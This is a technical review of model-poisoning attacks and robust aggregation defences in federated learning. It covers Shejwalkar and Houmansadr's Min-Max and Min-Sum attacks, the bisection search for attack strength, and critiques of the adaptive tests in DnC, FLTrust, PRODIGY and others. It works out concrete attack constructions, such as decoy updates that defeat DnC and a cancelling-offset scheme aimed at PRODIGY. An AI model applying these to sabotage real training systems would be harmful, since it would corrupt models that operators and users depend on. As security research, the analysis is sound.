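- **Inverse unit vector:** p = −ḡ/‖ḡ‖, which points straight back along the honest mean.
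- **Inverse standard deviation:** p = −(σ₁, …, σ_d), where σₖ is the standard deviation of the honest updates in coordinate k. It shifts each coordinate most where honest clients disagree most.
- **Inverse sign:** p = −sign(ḡ), which shifts every coordinate by the same amount against the sign of its honest mean.

Suppose a model has two weights, the honest mean is (0.3, −0.4) and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.1. The inverse unit vector is (−0.6, 0.8), the inverse standard deviation is (−0.2, −0.1), and the inverse sign is (−1, 1). These vectors have different lengths, so a γ of 2 produces a perturbation of a different size for each. They also differ in how directly they oppose training. The inner product with the honest mean is −0.5 for the inverse unit vector and −0.7 for the inverse sign, but only −0.02 for the inverse standard deviation. With other numbers, the inner product for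 the inverse standard deviation could be positive, because this vector lowers every coordinate of the gradient whether or not that hinders the current step.

The form covers most earlier attacks. Inner product manipulation, which sends −ε · ḡ, uses the inverse unit vector with γ = (1 + ε)‖ḡ‖. *A Little Is Enough* shifts along the standard deviation with a fixed strength. Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum uses the sign direction but starts from the received model (an update of zero) rather than the honest mean.

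### Rewriting the goal for each rule

If Krum returns the malicious update m, the aggregate is γ‖p‖ away from the honest mean. The attacker therefore looks for the largest γ at which Krum still returns m.

How large can it be? The comparison of Krum scores made earlier for *A Little Is Enough* also gives this limit. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and d independent coordinates with the same standard deviation σ, an honest update scores about 76dσ². Only 29 honest neighbours add to the malicious update's score, so it wins as long as

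29 · (dσ² + γ²‖p‖²) < 76dσ²

which gives γ‖p‖ < 1.27 · √d · σ. A typical honest update lies √d · σ from the mean, so Krum can select a malicious update that is 27% farther out than that.

Under Multi-Krum, the server averages several selected updates, so the attacker looks for the largest γ at which all f malicious updates are selected. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, Multi-Krum can select at most 27 updates. If all ten malicious updates are among those 27, they make up 37% of the average, although the attacker controls only 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack Bulyan in the same way, because its first step selects updates as Multi-Krum does. Requiring all f malicious updates to be selected is a shortcut, since nine selected updates with a larger γ might move the average farther than ten with a smaller one.

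The trimmed mean and median reject no client outright, so the attacker maximises the distance directly. For the trimmed mean, the distance stops growing once the malicious update m lies outside the honest range in every coordinate. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and normally distributed honest values, an attacker can shift the trimmed mean by at most about 0.42σ in each coordinate.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

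An attacker who does not know the rule cannot run a copy of it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace the rule with a general condition, that the malicious update must not be more of an outlier than the honest updates are. They give two versions. In Min-Max, the attacker takes the largest γ for which

max ‖m − gᵢ‖ ≤ max ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

The malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the attacker takes the largest γ for which

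Σ ‖m − gᵢ‖² ≤ the largest value, over honest updates gⱼ, of Σ ‖gⱼ − gᵢ‖²

with both sums running over all honest updates gᵢ. Since m starts from the mean of those same updates, this simplifies to

γ‖p‖ ≤ max ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖

The malicious update can be as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update. An attacker can compute this γ without a search.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say the two attacks' results differ because Min-Max allows a much larger shift. Whether it does depends on how the honest updates are arranged. In the one-coordinate example with values from 0.8 to 1.2, both attacks allow a shift of 0.2. Suppose instead that two honest clients send (1, 1) and two send (−1, 1), so they disagree about the first weight and agree about the second. Along the inverse unit vector, Min-Sum allows γ = 1, and the malicious update is (0, 0). Min-Max allows γ = √3, and the malicious update is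 (0, −0.73), whose second coordinate has the opposite sign to every honest client's.

Both limits shrink when honest updates lie close together relative to their length, and *FedReview* (2024) reports that this can make the attacks useless. Along the inverse unit vector, the malicious update equals −λḡ with λ = γ/‖ḡ‖ − 1. If 20% of clients send this and the server simply averages, the result is (0.8 − 0.2λ)ḡ. At λ = 1, the model still moves in the right direction, at 60% of its normal speed. In tests on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, λ had to exceed 2 before the attack worked, and Min-Max did not reach that value. According to *FedReview*, its results differ from earlier ones because clients in earlier experiments usually sent gradients or the result of only a few training steps, while clients in practical systems train for longer between rounds.

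### Searching for γ

For the other rules, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find γ by bisection. The search needs a yes-or-no test, such as whether Krum returns the malicious update. After a "no", it lowers γ by half the current step. After a "yes", it records γ as the best value so far and raises it by half the step. It then halves the step and tests again. Suppose that γ and the step both start at 10 and that the rule accepts any γ up to 3.2. The search tries

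10, 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125, 3.4375, …

and closes in on 3.2. Fang and colleagues only ever halve, so from the same start they would have stopped at 2.5. Halving always finds at least half of the largest acceptable value, provided that it starts above that value. The finer search can therefore at most double γ.

The algorithm as printed is flawed because it sets the first step to half the starting value. From 10 it tries 7.5, 6.25, 5.625 and so on, so it never falls below 5 and cannot find 3.2. Setting the first step equal to the starting value fixes this. The released code may contain either version, so it needs checking before use.

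Bisection also assumes that a larger γ is never easier to hide than a smaller one. Suppose a rule accepts an update only if its length is within 20% of the usual length, and the honest mean has length 1. Along the inverse unit vector, the malicious update has length |1 − γ|, so the rule accepts γ up to 0.2, rejects everything between 0.2 and 1.8, and accepts again from 1.8 to 2.2. Starting from 10 with a step of 10, the search tries 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125, all of which are rejected, and settles at 0.2, where the malicious update is 0.8ḡ and nearly harmless. A tester who relied on bisection would declare the rule safe and miss γ = 2.2, where the malicious update is −1.2ḡ, a complete reversal.

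*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by testing its defence, CRAFT, against a grid of γ values. CRAFT gives each client a trust weight instead of accepting or rejecting it, so a moderate γ can do more damage than a large one if it gets a higher weight. The attacker runs every candidate γ through the complete defence and keeps the one that does the most damage after weighting.

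### Results by what the attacker knows

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made 20% of clients malicious and used four datasets. They trained two networks, Alexnet and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, and a small network on MNIST with 100 clients. For Purchase, they used 80 clients and trained a model to sort shopping records into 100 classes. FEMNIST consists of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, each of whom is a client, and the server samples 60 of them per round. They reported the accuracy of the best model from any round, so an attack that only ruins the last few rounds doesn't lower the reported accuracy. They averaged each result over three runs.

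The table gives the attack impact in points for CIFAR-10 with Alexnet. The last two columns show the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum.

| Aggregation rule | Fang and colleagues' attack, full knowledge | Knows rule and updates | Knows rule only | Knows updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 21.8 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
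| Bulyan | 12.3 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 12.9 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |

The paper's text disagrees with its detailed results in several places, and one of these affects a figure quoted earlier. For attackers who cannot see the honest updates, the introduction gives impacts of 45.6 points with knowledge of the rule and 44.5 without it. In the detailed results, those numbers belong to attackers on Bulyan who can see the updates. For attackers who cannot, the impacts were 34.6 points with knowledge of the rule and 41.1 without it. Hiding the rule still gave no protection, but the attackers who knew it clearly did not make the best use of it, since they did worse than those who did not.

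#### Seeing the honest updates

On trimmed mean, an attacker who knew the rule gained only 0.8 points from also seeing the honest updates. On Krum the gain was 0.5 points, but there was little room for a larger one, because both attacks cut accuracy from 53.5% to nearly the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With VGG11, where accuracy could fall further, the impact on Krum was 49.1 points with the honest updates and 32.2 without. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ most, the impact was 30.0 points with the honest updates and 2.9 without.

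An attacker needs more accurate estimates to beat Krum than to shift a trimmed mean. Under Krum, a malicious update has to score better than one particular honest update, and a small error in estimating the scores can mean that Krum never selects a malicious one. A trimmed mean shifts if the malicious values lie towards the edge of the honest range, so a rough estimate of that range is enough.

#### Knowing the rule

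In the table, an attacker who knew neither the rule nor the updates still had an impact of 30 to 41 points. This is roughly what we would expect for the trimmed mean. When honest updates are independent, Min-Max allows a γ of about 1 along the inverse standard deviation. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, that shifts the trimmed mean by about 0.31σ per coordinate, about three-quarters of the 0.42σ possible with full knowledge.

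The last two columns overstate the damage, however, because an attacker who does not know the rule also does not know whether to use Min-Max or Min-Sum. With no knowledge of either kind, Min-Max had an impact of 13.7 points on Krum, compared with 30.2 for Min-Sum. On trimmed mean, Min-Max had the larger impact, 38.7 points compared with 27.9. An attacker who used Min-Sum against trimmed mean would have done 17 points less damage than one who knew the rule.

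#### Older attacks as baselines

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks are 1.5 to 60 times as strong as earlier ones, but part of that margin comes from weak baselines. For Baruch and colleagues' attack, *A Little Is Enough*, they calculated the strength z from the total number of clients and the number of malicious ones. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the corrected formula gives a z of about 0.25 and the preprint's version about 0.47, while Baruch and colleagues had used z = 1 on CIFAR-10. On Purchase with Krum, this baseline attack raised accuracy by 15.8 points.

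Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum as starting from the honest mean. But Fang and colleagues started from the received model, and had found it less effective to start from the update Krum would otherwise have selected. If Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments followed their description, their baseline differed slightly from the original attack.

#### Fewer malicious clients per round

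Attacks on CIFAR-10 weakened when the server sampled only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. For an attacker with full knowledge and an Alexnet model, the impact fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points on trimmed mean and from 43.6 to 34.0 on Krum. A sample of 10 contains two malicious clients on average, but about 8% of samples contain none, and the model can recover in those rounds. Krum remained weak because selecting one malicious update is enough to spoil a round. When all clients took part, an attacker controlling only 5% of them reduced the accuracy of the model trained with Krum to that of random guessing.

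### The direction decides the result

On MNIST with Krum, an attacker who knew the rule but not the honest updates cut accuracy by 24.1 points using the inverse sign as the perturbation direction, but raised it by 4.7 points using the inverse unit vector. A tester who tried only the inverse unit vector would have concluded that Krum was safe on MNIST, even though this adaptive test tuned γ against Krum.

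The best direction was the inverse sign on MNIST and the inverse unit vector on Purchase. On CIFAR-10, the inverse standard deviation worked best against every rule in the table except Krum, where the inverse unit vector did better.

Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with Alexnet, most of the gain over Fang and colleagues' attack came from changing the direction. Their attack, which uses the sign direction, had an impact of 11 to 13 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack along the same direction, with the finer search and a goal written for Multi-Krum, reached 16.3 points. Switching to the inverse standard deviation raised the impact to about 36 points.

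For the trimmed mean too, the gap between 15.8 and 45.8 points probably comes from the direction of the malicious shifts rather than from better optimisation. With full knowledge, Fang and colleagues' attack already places the malicious values outside the honest range in every coordinate. This shifts the trimmed mean as far as possible against the direction of training, so a larger γ cannot shift it further. The two attacks differ in which side of the range they use. Fang and colleagues follow the sign of the current gradient, which can change from round to round, while the inverse standard deviation attack lowers every coordinate of the gradient in every round. These repeated shifts probably accumulate, as they did when Fang and colleagues lowered every weight under Krum.

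An attacker has to choose a direction before seeing the outcome, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest testing each direction in a simulation first. In the MNIST setting, the attacker has data from 20 clients, so it simulates a small federation with 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, attacks it along each direction, and uses the most effective one in the real system. In their tests, the best direction in the simulation was also the best in the full system. Their "agnostic" attacker, which does not know the server's rule, runs the simulation against several common rules and picks the direction that is most often the best.

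### What a fixed direction leaves untested

A model with a million weights has a million independent directions, and this method searches along only three directions, one at a time. A rule that fails on any of them is vulnerable, but one that survives all three may still fail against an attack in another direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left the search for the best direction to future work.

Their malicious clients also all send the same vector. This helps against Krum, but a server could catch them by looking for duplicates, so Fang and colleagues add small random differences between the malicious updates. Neither method gives malicious clients different roles, such as having some send updates only to make others look normal.

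The goal itself is another limitation, because distance from the honest mean is only a stand-in for lost accuracy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, argue that a prescribed direction does not guarantee a strong attack, and they optimise the malicious model itself. Their attacker starts from an estimate of the next honest model and trains it to give wrong answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. For an example with correct label y, the quantity to minimise is

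λ · ‖δ‖ + max(0, P_y − max P_j), with the inner maximum over all wrong labels j

Here δ is the change to the model, P_y is the probability that the changed model gives to the correct label, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term reaches zero once some wrong label is at least as probable as the correct one. The attacker then shrinks the change if necessary, so that the malicious update is no farther from the estimated honest update than the attacker's own clean updates are. Training determines the direction of the change, which can differ in every round. Zhang and colleagues report that this attack lowers accuracy more than six earlier ones do, even though the attacker knows neither the rule nor the honest updates.

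Optimising the attack separately in each round can also waste effort, since the shift in one round may undo the shift from the round before. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, attribute the limited success of earlier attacks against defended systems to this cancellation.

Testers still use the fixed-direction form. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) applies it to newer rules. The CRAFT experiments searched over the attack strength γ but used only the direction of inner product manipulation. With 9 of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT gave the attackers almost no weight on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, and less than their 36% share on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. These are good results against that direction at all the strengths tried, but CRAFT would need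 separate tests against the standard deviation and sign directions, which did far more damage than the inverse unit vector in some of the 2021 tests.

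## Defences tested by their own authors

The researchers who proposed CRAFT also chose the attack they tested it with. Many defence papers do the same, and it has advantages. Authors know every step of their defence, have working code, and can attack it while they can still change the design. But they also benefit when the attack fails, since a defence that fails its authors' own test is hard to publish. An attack may do little damage because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and authors have little incentive to check whether the attack is weak.

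### Rejecting updates by their effect on the model

Fang and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their attacks. The server holds a small validation dataset and already uses some robust rule F. In each round it does the following:

1. For each update gᵢ, it computes F with all updates and again without gᵢ.
2. It applies both results to the current model and measures the loss, the error rate or both on the validation data.
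3. It gives gᵢ a low score if the model does better without it.
4. It rejects the updates with the lowest scores and aggregates the rest.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr broke this defence with malicious clients that add a huge vector to an honest update. The attack works because F is robust. Suppose F is Multi-Krum, set to discard f updates and average the others. With all updates present, it discards the f huge ones and averages the n − f honest ones. If the server leaves out one malicious update, Multi-Krum discards the other f − 1 and one honest update. If the server leaves out an honest update instead, Multi-Krum discards all f malicious ones. Either way, it averages n − f − 1 honest updates and the result barely changes, so malicious and honest updates get nearly the same score.

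The same thing happens with a trimmed mean in the running example, where two malicious clients send 100. The trimmed mean of all ten values is 1.05. Removing one of the 100s lowers it to 1.02, and removing one of the honest values leaves it between 1.02 and 1.07. If the validation loss is lowest at the honest mean of 1.0, both malicious values tie with the honest 1.2 for the lowest score. A server that rejects two of these three at random keeps a value of 100 with probability 2/3, in which case the eight remaining values average 13.35.

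This assumes the server takes a plain average of what it keeps. If it applied the trimmed mean again, dropping two values at each end, it would remove the remaining 100. The damage Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured is consistent with a plain average. They tested the version built on the trimmed mean. The table gives attack impacts in points for attackers with full knowledge.

| Dataset | Fang and colleagues' attack, trimmed mean alone | Same attack, with rejection | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack, trimmed mean alone | Their attack, with rejection |
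|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Alexnet) | 15.8 | 8.9 | 45.8 | 56.3 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 84.2 |
| Purchase | 1.8 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 89.2 |

Rejection helped against Fang and colleagues' own attack on all three datasets. But with rejection in place, huge updates reduced the model to roughly random guessing, and the server would have done better with the trimmed mean alone. Attackers who could not see the honest updates did nearly the same damage as those who could.

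Fang and colleagues had found this use of validation data ineffective in many cases, according to the later paper *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), and had not claimed that their defence solved the problem.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence of their own, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). Its premise is that malicious updates can do harm only if they lie far from the honest ones in some direction, and that the updates as a whole will then vary most along that direction. The server works as follows:

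1. It picks b coordinates at random and ignores the others for now.
2. It subtracts the mean μ of the shortened updates and finds the unit vector v along which they vary most.
3. It gives each shortened update g̃ᵢ the score ⟨g̃ᵢ − μ, v⟩².
4. It discards the c · f updates with the highest scores.

The server can repeat these steps with new random coordinates. It then averages the full updates that survived every repetition. Using random coordinates makes the computation feasible for models with a million weights. For CIFAR-10, MNIST and Purchase, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set b = 10,000 and c = 1 and ran the steps once per round.

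The paper that introduced DnC also tests it with an adaptive attack. This attack reuses the paper's attack on Multi-Krum, with γ set to the largest value at which DnC keeps every malicious update. The attacker knows everything except which coordinates DnC picks at random.

On CIFAR-10 with Alexnet, the worst impact of any attack on DnC was 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for the best earlier rule. With VGG11 it was 6.3 points, compared with 32.5. The adaptive attack was the most damaging in both cases, and also on MNIST and Purchase, as a tailored attack should be. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 11.6 to 1.8 points on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST, but the improvement is smaller in the detailed results, where an older rule that discards updates with unusual directions had worst impacts of only 3.4 on Purchase and 2.5 on MNIST.

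Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also reported where DnC fails. On FEMNIST, whose clients have very different data, attackers who saw the honest updates cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% with Min-Sum, which uses no knowledge of the aggregation rule. That is an impact of 79.3 points, compared with 78.6 for the adaptive attack. When attackers could not see the honest updates, the worst impact was 12.7 points, from an attack designed for other rules, compared with 10.2 for the adaptive attack. The adaptive search therefore did not find the best attack in either setting.

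The search also leaves out attacks in which malicious clients play different roles. DnC examines only one direction in each pass, so one malicious client can act as a decoy for another. Suppose eight honest clients send (1, 1), one malicious client sends (1000, 1) and another sends (112, −100). The ten updates vary most along the first coordinate, where their mean is 112. The decoy scores 888² = 788,544, each honest client scores 111² = 12,321, and the second malicious client scores 0. DnC discards two updates, the decoy and an honest one. The average of the rest is about (14.9, −11.6), so the second coordinate has the wrong sign.

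The attacker can push this average as far as it likes by using larger numbers. Choosing coordinates at random helps the server little in a large model, because the attacker can spread both shifts over all coordinates. DnC's proof does not rule out the decoy either, because it assumes a limit on how much the malicious updates vary among themselves. A server could limit the damage by shortening very long updates first, or by running the filter again on the updates that remain. DnC as published does not shorten updates, and it starts each repetition from the full set.

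### FLTrust

Cao and colleagues give the server a small clean dataset of its own, which they call the root dataset. It has 100 examples by default, few enough for the operator's employees to label by hand. In every round the server trains on these examples as a client would and obtains its own update g₀. It then gives each client a trust score,

Tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, and computes

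F = Σ Tᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points more than 90 degrees away from g₀, and it rescales all updates to the same length, so a huge update has no extra influence. The server still needs its clients' updates. On MNIST with heterogeneous data, a model trained only on the root dataset had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

It follows from the formula that

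⟨F, g₀⟩ = ‖g₀‖² · Σ Tᵢ² / Σ Tᵢ

which cannot be negative. Whatever the malicious clients send, the aggregate never points against the server's own update, even if they are in the majority. This helps to explain why Cao and colleagues could make 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset, with little loss of accuracy. But training needs an aggregate that agrees with the true gradient, and g₀ is only an estimate of it from 100 examples.

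#### The adaptive attack

Cao and colleagues adapted the directed-deviation attack of Fang and colleagues to target FLTrust. Their attacker knows everything, including g₀. The attack starts from the existing attack on the trimmed mean and improves one malicious update at a time. It draws a random vector, checks how adding a small multiple of it to the update changes the objective, and moves the update forwards or backwards along that vector depending on the result. It repeats this step 100 times for each malicious update in every round.

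The table gives FLTrust's error rates, in percent, when 20% of clients are malicious. HAR contains smartphone motion data, and CH-MNIST contains tissue images from cancer patients.

| Dataset | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar client data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
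| HAR | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| CH-MNIST | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The adaptive attack did no better than its starting point on any dataset. FLTrust may have left nothing to gain, but the search was too weak to establish this. The MNIST network has more than 100,000 weights, so 100 random directions capture on average less than 0.1% of the squared length of the objective's gradient. Cao and colleagues used random directions because they considered the exact gradient impractical to compute. However, their objective consists of inner products and a ratio, so standard machine-learning software can compute its gradient with little more computation than it takes to evaluate the objective.

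The adaptive attack did succeed in other tests. Cao and colleagues tried a variant of FLTrust that also includes the server's own update in the average, with full trust. The attack raised the variant's error rate to 94%, while no other attack raised it above 10%. Their own testing helped them reject a worse design.

The attack also did far more damage when the root dataset was unbalanced. With 80% of the root examples from one class, on heterogeneous MNIST, the error rate was 11% without an attack, 16% under the trimmed-mean attack and 90% under the adaptive one. With 40% from one class, the error rate was 8% under either attack. An operator considering FLTrust therefore needs to know how closely the root dataset resembles the clients' data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

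#### Tests by others

FLTrust has held up well in later tests. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) introduced an attack in which malicious clients never communicate with each other. It defeated every defence they tried except FLTrust. Across eight settings and seven attacks, the largest impact on FLTrust was 12.25 points. None of the seven was tailored to FLTrust, and the root dataset was close to balanced. Mouri and colleagues object to FLTrust because, they argue, a server in federated learning should not hold any client data.

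*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust against data poisoning with ten clients. FLTrust never excluded a malicious client completely, but malicious clients had lower average trust scores (0.16 to 0.29) than honest ones (0.38 to 0.43). The attacks almost never succeeded until all ten clients were malicious.

These malicious clients did not try to raise their trust scores. An attacker who knew g₀ could send an update at 60 degrees to it and receive a score of 0.5, higher than the average honest client's score in that experiment. The part of the update perpendicular to g₀ would then be about 87% of its full length, and the attacker could choose that part's direction. Cao and colleagues' attacker knew enough to do this, but its random search was unlikely to find the most harmful direction.

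### Attacks tailored to newer rules

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* applies outside scrutiny to several newer defences, though not to DnC or FLTrust. Its attacks on three of them work as follows:

- **FLAME** shortens updates that are longer than the median, groups them by angle and averages the largest group. The attacker starts from an update that plants a backdoor and shortens it to pass the length limit. It then turns the update towards the honest mean until its angle to every honest update is no larger than the largest angle between two honest ones.
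- **MDAM** has clients send momentum instead of gradients, and keeps the n − f vectors that lie closest together. The attacker moves a backdoor vector towards the honest mean until it is no farther from the honest vectors than they are from each other.
- **Centred clipping** shortens updates longer than a limit τ and rejects none. The attacker shifts an honest update against its own sign as far as it can without exceeding τ. If honest updates have length 1 and τ is 10, a fifth of the clients can reverse the average, since 0.8 − 0.2 · 10 = −1.2.

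The description of centred clipping is simplified. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) gives a fuller version, in which the server limits each update's distance from the previous round's aggregate rather than the update's length. An attacker would then have to stay within τ of that aggregate.

A fourth target, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from that client's past updates. Those past updates were hard to include in the optimisation, so the attack on FLDetector is general and only keeps malicious updates close to honest ones.

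The paper reports successful attacks on all these defences. It also reports that an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the successful attacks also had a different goal, which was to plant backdoors. By contrast, Mouri and colleagues found that the untailored Min-Max attack lowered FLAME's accuracy by 20 to 68 points in their eight settings. Researchers who propose a new attack benefit when older attacks look weak, as do researchers who propose a defence.

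### Self-tests in recent defences

Papers from 2025 still contain adaptive tests that had little chance of breaking the defence. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the last 50 aggregates to find the directions in which training usually moves. The server runs Krum on the part of each update that lies along those directions, then discards selected updates whose remaining part is too long.

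Tripathi and colleagues designed two attacks on this rule. In the one they call strongest, the attacker takes a harmful direction, keeps the part that lies along the usual directions, and scales the rest to the permitted length. This gets the update past the length check, but nothing in the attack's design makes Krum select it. On very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, mean accuracy over the training rounds was 49.7% under this attack, higher than the 44.5% with no attack. Mislabelled training data, which require no knowledge of the rule, reduced it to 39.0%.

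Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who track the server's estimated directions during training might do more damage. They also left out what they call the original attack on DnC because they considered the coordination it needs unrealistic, even though their threat model allows malicious clients to collude.

Ergisi and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge who controls colluding clients. Their rule, PRODIGY, gives more trust to updates that lie close to others, but penalises groups that are suspiciously alike. For each client, it takes the f closest updates, including the client's own, and multiplies the trust score by

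(standard deviation of these f updates) / (length of their mean)

The tests include *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, each with a search for the most damaging strength. In both attacks, the malicious updates are identical to one another, so their standard deviation and trust scores are zero at every strength, and the search could not have found an attack that works.

PRODIGY did worse against a simple attack than against *A Little Is Enough*, a much more complex one. In the simple attack, each malicious client sent the negative of its own gradient, so the malicious updates differed from one another. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, and very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 37% under this attack and 62% under *A Little Is Enough*.

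An attack tailored to PRODIGY could combine the two ideas. Malicious client i would send

m + δᵢ, with δ₁ + … + δ_f = 0

The differences δᵢ would be about as large as those between honest clients, so the malicious updates would no longer look too similar. Because the differences cancel, the average of the malicious updates would still be m. Ergisi and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and they leave the search for the best colluding attack to future work.

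## An attack on aggregators with proven error bounds

A failed attack is poor evidence for a defence when the attack may have been weak. A proven error bound avoids this problem because it limits the damage from every possible attack, including untried ones. Statisticians have proved such bounds for a family of aggregation rules, even against attackers who see every honest update, and the bounds do not grow with the size of the model. However, *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack that reduced some models trained with these rules to random guessing. HIDRA works because the versions of the rules that people run on neural networks differ from the versions in the proofs, so it does not contradict the proofs.

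### Bias and the number of parameters

Choudhary and colleagues judge a rule by its bias, the largest distance that an attacker can put between the aggregate and the honest mean:

bias(F) = max ‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖

The maximum is over everything the malicious clients could send. From here on, ε is the malicious share of clients, f/n, not the strength of inner product manipulation. σ² is the greatest variance of the honest updates along any single direction, and d is the number of coordinates. "Weak" rules, which include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, have a bias of up to order √(εd) · σ. "Strong" rules keep it to order √ε · σ, which does not depend on d. For a model with a million parameters, the weak bound is √1,000,000 = 1,000 times as large as the strong one.

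The extra factor arises because errors in separate coordinates add up. An attacker can shift a trimmed mean by order √ε · σ in each of the d coordinates, which makes the total shift √d times as long as the shift in one. The factor does not appear in κ, the measure from the start of this report, because κ compares the error with V, the variance summed over all coordinates. If the noise is normal with variance 1 in every coordinate, σ² is 1 but V is d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, make the same point about the assumptions behind earlier proofs.

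Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that no rule can guarantee an error below order √ε · σ without further assumptions about the honest updates. This is because, as in the lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues, the server cannot tell unusual honest updates from malicious ones. A share ε of the updates at a distance σ/√ε from the rest moves the mean by ε · σ/√ε = √ε · σ and adds at most σ² to the variance, so the server risks an error of about √ε · σ whether it keeps or discards them.

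Few federations could reach the worst-case gap of 1,000. The updates of n clients can differ from their mean in at most n − 1 independent directions, so V is at most (n − 1)σ² when both are measured on the updates themselves, as Choudhary and colleagues do. The bias of a trimmed mean is of order √(εV), so it can exceed the strong bound by at most a factor of about √(n − 1). That factor is about 10 with 100 clients, and it would take about a million clients to reach 1,000.

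### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

In a large model, a server cannot find malicious updates by examining them one at a time. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, an honest update to a model with d parameters lies about √d · σ from the mean, which is 1,000σ for a million parameters. If 20% of clients all send the same vector at that distance, none of their updates looks unusual on its own, but together they move the average by 200σ. They stand out as a group because they all deviate from the mean in the same direction, while honest updates deviate in many directions. This raises the variance along the shared direction from σ² to about 160,000σ².

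Strong rules look for this direction. Most of them follow the same procedure, starting with equal weights for all updates:

1. The server computes the weighted mean μ and the direction v along which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance along v is below a threshold ξ, it returns μ.
3. Otherwise it gives each update the score ⟨gᵢ − μ, v⟩² and multiplies the update's weight by 1 − (score / largest score).
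4. It goes back to the first step.

The update with the largest score gets a weight of zero, so every pass removes at least one update. The threshold has to be well above σ², or the filter would discard honest updates. Implementations have used ξ = √20 · σ², about 4.5σ², and some theoretical work uses 9σ². The server therefore needs an estimate of σ² in advance, usually from clean updates.

A short calculation shows why low variance limits the bias. If the malicious updates lie on average at a distance a from the honest mean, they add ε(1 − ε)a² to the variance along that direction. Once no direction has a variance above ξ, a is at most √(ξ / (ε(1 − ε))). The malicious updates then shift the mean by εa, which is at most

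√(εξ / (1 − ε))

and this is of order √ε · σ. The full proofs also have to account for honest updates that the filter removes by mistake.

The server has to recompute the direction in each pass because malicious clients can spread their updates over several directions. Divide-and-Conquer does not recompute it, and Choudhary and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 coordinates of real gradients that an attacker can use a decoy to make Divide-and-Conquer's bias arbitrarily large.

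### Splitting the model into chunks

The textbook method for finding v computes a d × d covariance matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that one processor core needs about 150 seconds to find the direction for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with the cube of d, so finding it once for a million parameters would take nearly five years, and the filter needs many passes. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), which aimed to make these filters usable, reported that they scaled to hundreds of dimensions.

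To keep the computation manageable, Zhu and colleagues cut each layer of the network into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each chunk separately. They tested two filters, Filtering and No-Regret, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Both did well against every attack tried, while each of the older rules failed against at least one. But all the attacks came from earlier papers, and none was designed for a filter of this kind. The paper's theorems are about filters applied to the whole vector. Zhu and colleagues mention that splitting the parameters into K groups increases the number of samples needed by a factor of √K, but they leave out the details.

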